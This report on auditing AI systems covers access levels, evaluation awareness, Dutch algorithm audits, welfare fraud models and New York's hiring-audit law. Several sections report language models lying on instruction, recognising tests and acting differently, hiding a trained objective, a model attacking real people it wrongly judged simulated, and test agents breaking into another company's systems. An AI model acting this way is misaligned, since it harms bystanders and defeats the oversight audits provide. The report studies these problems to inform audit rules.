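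The result for computing power is less relevant to practice. An auditor needs little computing power to find a gap by subtracting one average from another, whereas the auditor model had to learn from examples how to estimate it. More queries improve the estimate with either method.

#### Substituted answers

In the second simulation, a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's response to another. The researchers chose the second input so that the answer flipped but looked plausible. They measured detection using AUROC, the probability that the auditor model rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1.

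With only yes-or-no outputs, the auditor model scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. A "yes" looks the same whichever input it belongs to. On average, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. Access to the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger auditor model rarely helped.

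Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, so full access still left many mistakes. The result also depends on how careful the deception is. When the researchers used a simpler substitution, the numerical score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly.

Outsiders can sometimes detect false answers from outputs alone, despite the score of 0.50. That score came from an auditor model that had no canaries and no information about the real answers. In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the auditor sees only outputs but knows some true answers, and so can catch a provider that changes them. An auditor who cannot obtain internal data should therefore try to collect genuine answers before the provider knows about the audit.

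#### Lies by language models

The third simulation used transcripts of four language models answering whether simple statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The auditor model received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Internal access mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the single hidden layer closest to the output. That layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could almost replace it: the auditor model scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. A company that refuses to open its model could therefore provide much more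 data instead, although how well this works varies between models. From the reply text alone, the score was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 for the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 for new kinds, a drop that an auditor who tested only familiar lies would have missed. In one new kind, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, a model chose a wrong option when the user had stated a harmful purpose, and on those lies the detectors for the Llama and Mistral models were no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new lies worse, probably because the auditor model learned details specific to the old ones.

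#### How far the results apply

The first two simulations used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so their exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial hiring tool. The third used real language models, but most of the lies it tested were told on instruction, and these may differ from lies that arise in other ways. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case, and in the first two simulations they trained the auditor model on more than 1,000 models similar to those it would examine. Someone auditing one company's tool has nothing comparable. Another method might do better with the same resources, so a low score does not prove that a task is impossible.

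Goyal and colleagues present their method as a way for researchers to inform rules on access, not as a procedure for a real audit. The main finding is persuasive for that purpose because it follows from the nature of the questions as well as from the measurements. A rule that gives every auditor the same access would give some more than they need and others too little.

### When black-box access is enough

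This finding bears on a claim Google made in 2021 while lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act. Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called that claim unsubstantiated and argued for much deeper access.

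Audits can involve three kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access covers the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company built and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

One argument against relying on black-box tests is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors must guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. White-box methods can search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would do the most damage. Auditors can also retrain a model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

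Casper and colleagues also point out that a system can pass a statistical fairness test while its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the outputs without correcting the reasoning. They are sceptical of explanations derived from outputs alone, which often fail to identify what caused a decision. Asking a language model to explain its answer does not solve this, because the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer.

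*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen, who also worked on the three simulations, and Rohan Alur, instead treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests provide evidence about the particular system under audit, work for any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Cen and Alur also write that the results of these tests are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the provider and the model respond to the auditor as they would to any other user.

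The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Neither side thinks that output tests are useless or that they are enough to answer every question, and what an auditor needs depends on the question being asked.

| Question about the hiring tool | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do invitation rates differ between groups? | Real outcomes, data on the groups and a large enough sample |
| Does mentioning a career break lower the score? | Permission to submit pairs of test applications |
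| Are the answers to the auditor genuine? | Answers known from ordinary use, or internal data |
| Where in the model or its training did a bias arise? | Internal access, training data or both |
| Did the company know about the fault? | Its documents and internal test results |
| Could a rare input cause a serious failure? | Internal access to search better, though no method can rule it out |

Casper and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for the first two questions, which are central to a discrimination audit, but convincing for the others. An experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite supports the claim for hidden faults. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries did not. The experiment illustrates the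 advantage of fuller access, but it had too few teams to measure that advantage reliably.

White-box access has limits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and an internal signal that works on one problem can fail on a related one, as with the lie detectors. For a hiring tool, outside-the-box access may be worth more. The company's own test results could show at once that it knew about the career-break problem, which an analysis of millions of parameters could not. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents, so their experiments do not test its value.

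Companies' worries about leaks justify controlling deeper access, but not refusing it. Auditors can work at the company's offices or run their analyses remotely on its servers, without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections and financial audits, where outsiders regularly handle secrets under strict rules.

### When the model recognises a test

An audit of a large language model can go wrong even if the provider is honest, because the model may detect signs of a test and respond differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

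In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Some tests were easy to spot, perhaps because real users rarely write prompts like those in benchmarks.

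This is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies, which should have made no difference. Their real conversations also came largely from chats and coding sessions, so models might be better or worse at recognising a fictitious job application. They measured what models can tell when asked, not whether models notice unprompted or act on it.

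How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it can recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the newer version mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11%, but when asked, it identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, reports the same fall in mentions but different detection rates, rising from 72% to 80%.

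Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. This effect would make audit results too favourable. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

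The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all distinguished tests from real use in their internal calculations, but this difference does not necessarily affect their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing safety-related behaviour as separate questions. It warns that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which one the researchers measured.

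In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, automated analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) objects in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell in which direction to correct the results.

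An auditor also cannot assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. An auditor who dismissed such results because of the model's belief would have missed a danger to real people.

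Signs that a model recognises a test can now prevent evaluators from reaching a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model for this reason. Apollo Research (2026) expects such awareness to become harder to detect as models become more capable, because they will probably also get better at concealing it. This strengthens the case for internal access in audits of general behaviour, which lets researchers look for signs of awareness that a model does not put into words.

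A hiring audit is less exposed to this problem if it does not rely only on invented applications. A language model might recognise forty nearly identical CVs as a test and grade them more evenly than usual. But the tool scored the chain's 1,000 real applicants in ordinary use, so comparing their invitation rates avoids this weakness. The auditor can also check the results from the invented applications by rewriting some real ones with a single detail changed and submitting them through the ordinary application form, among the day's other candidates. The chain would have to make sure that recruiters did not invite these fictitious candidates.

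## What audits of systems in use have found

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the evidence from audits comes from systems that people checked for other reasons. Most well-documented cases involve governments, because public auditors can demand their records and journalists can request them under freedom-of-information laws.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework of questions to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Three met the basic requirements. The other six failed, each with a high risk remaining on at least one important point, such as access rights, bias or control over a supplier.

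| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for pandemic business support | IT controls |
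| Benefits department | Assesses applications for rent allowance | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Control over the supplier, no data protection assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Control over the supplier, IT controls |
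| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No bias checks, no data protection assessment, unnecessary data |

The identity office had outsourced its photo checker under a contract that had no clear terms about the algorithm. The office could not see how the algorithm worked or check whether it still worked as intended. For example, the office might not have known if the software wrongly rejected photographs of people with dark skin more often than those of other people.

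In its 2021 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that one minister had no information on the quality of an algorithm or on the documents behind its compliance with standards, and referred the auditors to the supplier. A deployer under the AI Act could face much the same problem, since it has no right to see the technical documentation.

The algorithm used by the agency that sends out traffic fines passed its audit, although it relies on data from another organisation, the vehicle registration authority. The agency had a written agreement with the authority on service quality, and it regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

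The most common weakness was in ordinary IT management. According to the Court's English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022), six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An employee could therefore have damaged the data or changed, without good reason, how the algorithm decided applications.

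The Court also found that organisations often took the absence of error messages as proof that an algorithm had processed every case. They did not always compare the number of cases going in with the number coming out, so an application could have disappeared unnoticed. The Enterprise Agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve its algorithm, but kept no analysis of the differences between what businesses had applied for and what they received. It could not show whether it had approved and rejected the right applications.

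Most organisations did not check for bias and did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The Court therefore could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged particular groups. This is evidence of missing checks, which is weaker than evidence of discrimination. Passing the audit is also limited evidence, because the framework mainly covers whether controls exist.

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, either decision trees or programs that exchange data. The two complex ones, for passport photographs and crime prediction, failed on several points, but so did the migration directorate's fairly simple search function. The search function and the photo checker both had outside suppliers. Nine cases are too few to tell whether complexity or outsourcing mattered more. The AI Act might not cover some of the simple algorithms, since Recital 12 excludes systems that only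 carry out rules written by people.

### What the organisations corrected

After the audit, Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, asked the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed the problems. The answers are attached to *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the interior ministry's letter to the Court. All six algorithms stayed in use.

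The identity office made the clearest corrections. It carried out the missing data protection assessment, set requirements for its supplier and began checking whether the supplier met them. The supplier could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The office also promised a register of its algorithms within six months. It argued that if the photo checks stopped, travellers' passports might fail at the border.

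The Enterprise Agency said it had fixed its one privacy problem and taken extra measures on the three other findings. Other organisations disputed that they had a problem. The benefits department replied that its general IT environment already controlled access, changes and backups for everything that ran in it, including the algorithm. The Social Insurance Bank replied that the Court's framework was designed mainly for self-learning systems, while its own algorithm followed fixed rules and had other safeguards. These replies are plausible, since a good control for a whole computer system can protect the algorithm inside it. But an auditor needs evidence that the control works for that algorithm, and in the Court's view the organisations had not provided enough.

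The police rejected the result outright. They argued that their Crime Anticipation System forecasts crime in neighbourhoods and makes no decisions about individuals, and that the Court had applied the GDPR when a separate law on police data governed the system. In answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the responsible minister added that the police-data law had introduced a duty to assess data protection only after the system was in use. The police had then concluded that the system did not meet the conditions for an assessment.

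The legal objection has some merit, because an auditor should use the criteria that apply to the organisation, but it does not address the Court's finding that nobody checked the forecasts for bias. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the system was in use nationwide. Forecasts that lead police to send more officers to a neighbourhood affect its residents, even if the system never names them. More patrols can also increase recorded crime, which may then influence later forecasts.

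The police had also collected data on nationality but did not use them in the calculations. Although the police rejected the audit's conclusion, they decided after talking to the auditors to block certain data on arrival instead of removing them later. The Netherlands Court of Audit still called the responses of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying.

The letter is better evidence of the repairs the organisations promised than of whether they made them, because the organisations described their own repairs, and officials from the ministries and the organisations themselves judged that the algorithms could safely stay in use.

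The Court later surveyed organisations about their AI systems for *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024). In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using faulty algorithms to assess offenders' risk of reoffending, according to *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The probation service was not among the nine organisations in the 2022 audit, so the inspection does not show whether those organisations kept their promises. It suggests, however, that four years of official attention had not prevented the use of faulty algorithms in a sensitive part of government.

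### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person into a score between 0 and 1. The city referred people in the highest-scoring tenth for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to show documents, but others received home visits.

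Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, the journalists obtained the source code, internal evaluations and the trained model itself. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead. The journalists found that the file containing the charts also included the data, without names or other direct identifiers, which the city had left in by accident.

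They could therefore run the model themselves. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for other characteristics, counting a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

| Comparison | How much more likely the model was to flag the first group |
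|---|---|
| Poor Dutch compared with good Dutch | About 2.2 times |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 times |
| An invented migrant mother compared with an invented single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

The results for parents show why it helps to change one characteristic at a time. In the real data, parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of everyone in the data. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone was a parent of one child, and left everything else the same, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

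The training data had serious weaknesses. Age influenced the scores more than anything else, and younger people scored higher. But only 52 people in the data (0.4%) were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

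The journalists did not receive the labels, which recorded whether each investigation had found fraud. They could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but they could not check whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, or whether a given score meant the same risk for both. Some of their invented people also had unlikely combinations of characteristics, and the city had used this version of the model only in 2020 and 2021. The figures are therefore strong evidence of how certain characteristics affected scores, but weaker evidence of how many real people the model treated unfairly.

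Rotterdam wrote code to test whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status too often, but told the journalists it had never used that code. It also said it suspended the model after its own assessments found bias that the city could not remove. Both statements can be true if those assessments used other tests.

The suspension came in 2021. A WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the decision to outside, government-backed auditors, who had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. Lighthouse Reports did not publish its findings until 2023, but they gave the public a much more exact account of the problem. The city accepted the journalists' general findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for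 migrant background, but it declined to share details of the replacement model it was building.

### Amsterdam: a fair model that failed in its pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find more incorrect applications among them. It used an algorithm whose calculations people can follow and only 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

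*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) describes how journalists tested the algorithm without seeing applicants' records. The city gave them the code and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing the records, so it ran their tests itself and gave them only the totals. This is much like the arrangement suggested earlier for the hotel chain's auditor. The journalists obtained results for eight demographic comparisons at three stages of the project, before and after the city tried to remove the bias.

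As in the COMPAS dispute, the verdict on fairness depends on the measure. The figures below are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
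| Share wrongly flagged among those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The measures conflict for a mathematical reason. Let s be the share of a group that the model flags, d the share of those flagged who did nothing to justify it, r the share flagged among people who needed no investigation, and b the share of the group who did need one. There are two ways to calculate the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, and they must agree:

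s × d = r × (1 − b)

If b, the share of applications that deserve investigation, differs between two groups, then s, d and r cannot all be the same for both groups unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. In these data, b was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so the model could not be equal on every measure. A more accurate model can still reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The size of the difference in b is also uncertain, because the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation involved subjective judgement.

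The city chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

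To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to cases of those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared in tests, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others.

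The city then tried the corrected model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register announced it for April to July. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was dropping the project.

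Investigations probably increased because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cutoff could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged in each group during those three months.

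The journalists had to trust the city's totals, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely matched internal reports. A bigger weakness was that the city could not reproduce some of its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the new figures for the corrected model differed somewhat from those it had published. An organisation can therefore cooperate fully with an audit and still lack the records the auditor needs.

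### Access refused and access with conditions

Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave journalists far more information than most organisations do. Researchers studying Denmark's welfare systems between 2022 and 2024 contacted NNIT, which develops fraud-control algorithms for the Danish benefits system. According to GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, NNIT cited confidentiality obligations and did not give further information about its contracts or disclose whether it had examined the risks to human rights before agreeing to the work. The refusal left outsiders unable to check what the company had promised to deliver, though it is not evidence that the algorithms were faulty.

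A company can also invite investigators and limit what they examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to material about the incident. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This was not an audit under the AI Act. The company and the investigators agreed the terms between themselves, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets them out:

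- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data.
- They could investigate seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation were out of scope.
- They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and could request more data, but could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.
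- They could not send questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Any auditor who needs a company's permission to return would face the same difficulty, however honest both sides are.

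Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside investigation of the incident. Under these terms, no independent party checked whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. A market surveillance authority investigating a high-risk system would not have to negotiate its questions with the company.

### How the faults came to light

The kind of evidence available largely determined which faults the auditors found.

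| Fault | Evidence that revealed it |
|---|---|
| No clear agreements with a supplier | Contracts and other documents |
| No overview of which staff had access | IT records and procedures |
| Rotterdam's model predicted fraud poorly | The city's internal evaluation |
| Poor Dutch raised a person's risk score | The model, run on individual records |
| The training data contained too few young people | The training data, compared with the city's population |
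| Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants | Expert checks of real applications |
| The corrected model reversed the bias | A trial on new applications |

Documents can be enough to show that an organisation has no control over its algorithm, and they can also point to a likely bias. Rotterdam's list of variables included language skills, which was reason to suspect a problem, but measuring the effect required access to the model. A document audit alone would have been misleading in Amsterdam, where the city had good documentation, a clear definition of fairness and test results showing that its correction had worked. Pulitzer Center, which republished MIT Technology Review's article on the project, presents the city as having followed emerging best practice. The remaining problems appeared only when the model assessed new applicants.

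Outside access mattered most in Rotterdam. The journalists discovered the lack of young people in the training data because the city made a mistake with the charts. Under the AI Act, an authority could demand such data and the missing labels, but a journalist could not. In Amsterdam, the city itself found the bias and stopped the project, while outsiders made the evidence public and showed how the correction had affected other groups.

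Some audits also led to more change than others. The identity office fixed its arrangements with its supplier because the Court had criticised them. Rotterdam had already suspended its model when the journalists began to examine it. Organisations also drop algorithms that work badly, cost too much or have become politically embarrassing, so not every system that stopped after criticism is a success for auditing.

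### Why these cases give no failure rate

Six of the nine Dutch algorithms failed, but the Court warned that its results did not support conclusions about government as a whole. It had chosen algorithms for their large effect on people and high risk of improper use. Even in a random sample of nine, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

The Court also limited its selection to systems in use, so it dropped two that it had originally chosen. One was the benefits department's risk model, out of use since July 2020. The Dutch data protection authority had already found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. A sample limited to systems in use will miss those withdrawn because of serious faults.

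The journalists' choice of cases depended on who would cooperate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. It focused on Rotterdam because the city gave it access, though it did not consider the city's use of algorithms especially new. Cities that refused may have had worse systems to hide or been more cautious about privacy. Journalists are also more likely to publish an investigation that finds discrimination than one that finds nothing, so published cases probably exaggerate how often audits find serious faults.

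The cases also don't show how many faults the auditors missed. Measuring that would require planting known faults in systems, or comparing several teams' independent audits of the same system. The three algorithms the Court passed may be sound, or they may have problems that questions about controls could not detect.

This evidence covers almost no private companies. Rotterdam's model became public because freedom-of-information law applied to the city, even though the consultancy Accenture had helped build it. A hotel chain that buys a hiring tool from a software company has no comparable duty to answer journalists, and a public audit office normally has no reason to examine the tool. These cases give no basis for estimating how often such tools fail, which could be more or less often than the Dutch government's algorithms.

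## How existing audit laws and documentation work in practice

Some laws already require private companies to commission audits. New York City's law has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. Both have been in force long enough for outsiders to count the audits and read the results.

### What New York's bias audit measures

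New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate, at minimum, the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor must then divide each rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio, the same calculation that produced 0.67 for the hotel chain. The rules do not require figures by age or disability, so an audit could miss a fault like the one in version 4.3, which lowered older applicants' scores because of their old vocational qualifications.

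If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 500 people from each of two groups, and 250 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them belong to one group and 20 to the other, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The required ratio does not reflect this disparity because it is calculated at the median rather than at the employer's cutoff.

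Small groups cause a different problem. In the city's own worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. Leaving them out avoids a meaningless ratio, but then nobody calculates one for the smallest groups. The example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

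Several employers may share one audit based on data the vendor has collected from all of them. Pooling the data helps with small samples, but an employer with unusual applicants or an unusual application form can post an average that poorly reflects its own hiring.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the metrics, the demographic categories and the reliability of the data that they encountered when their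 auditing firm wrote software to automate these audits.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

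An employer whose recruiters almost always follow the score could still claim that the score is only one factor. Two hotels in the same city could use the same tool, and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each hotel decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

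It would be wrong to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might:

- use no automated hiring tool
- use one but consider it outside the law
- not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but keep it private to avoid legal trouble
- have posted the audit where the students did not find it

Some of these are breaches and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They cannot calculate how many employers break the law because nobody keeps a list of those that use a covered tool. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a breach, because employers may send notices to candidates by email or post.

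The published audits are also a poor guide to how fair the tools are. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, but an employer with a bad result has a good reason not to post it, since a rejected applicant could use it in court. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. Not posting an audit, or deciding that the tool is not covered, may therefore be cheaper.

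Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits that employers did post. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so applicants have to search each employer's website.

A separate count by Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), similarly found only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. For that research, *Auditing Work* (2024), they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about how the law worked. The interviewees said auditors struggled to obtain data and disagreed over who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law left important terms vague, auditors, vendors and employers largely settled its meaning among themselves. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these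 problems are, but they help explain why so few audits appeared.

Most employers rent their tools from vendors, but the law puts duties only on employers. So even when an employer hires an auditor, usually neither of them can see the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

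*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services company, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years, and that when the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem with a hiring tool, the city routed only three correctly.

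Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, and the problems found were possible breaches, not proven ones. The comparison still reflects badly on the city, because the state's auditors found far more problems than it had, and vague wording in the law cannot fully explain the difference. The two complaints are almost no evidence that employers complied. Applicants who don't know that a tool scored them won't complain about it, and calls from those who do know may have been sent to the wrong office.

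Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, although their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates each platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. The public therefore knows which companies owe an audit, which is not the case for employers in New York. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) could thus name two newly designated platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had not published a report by December 2025.

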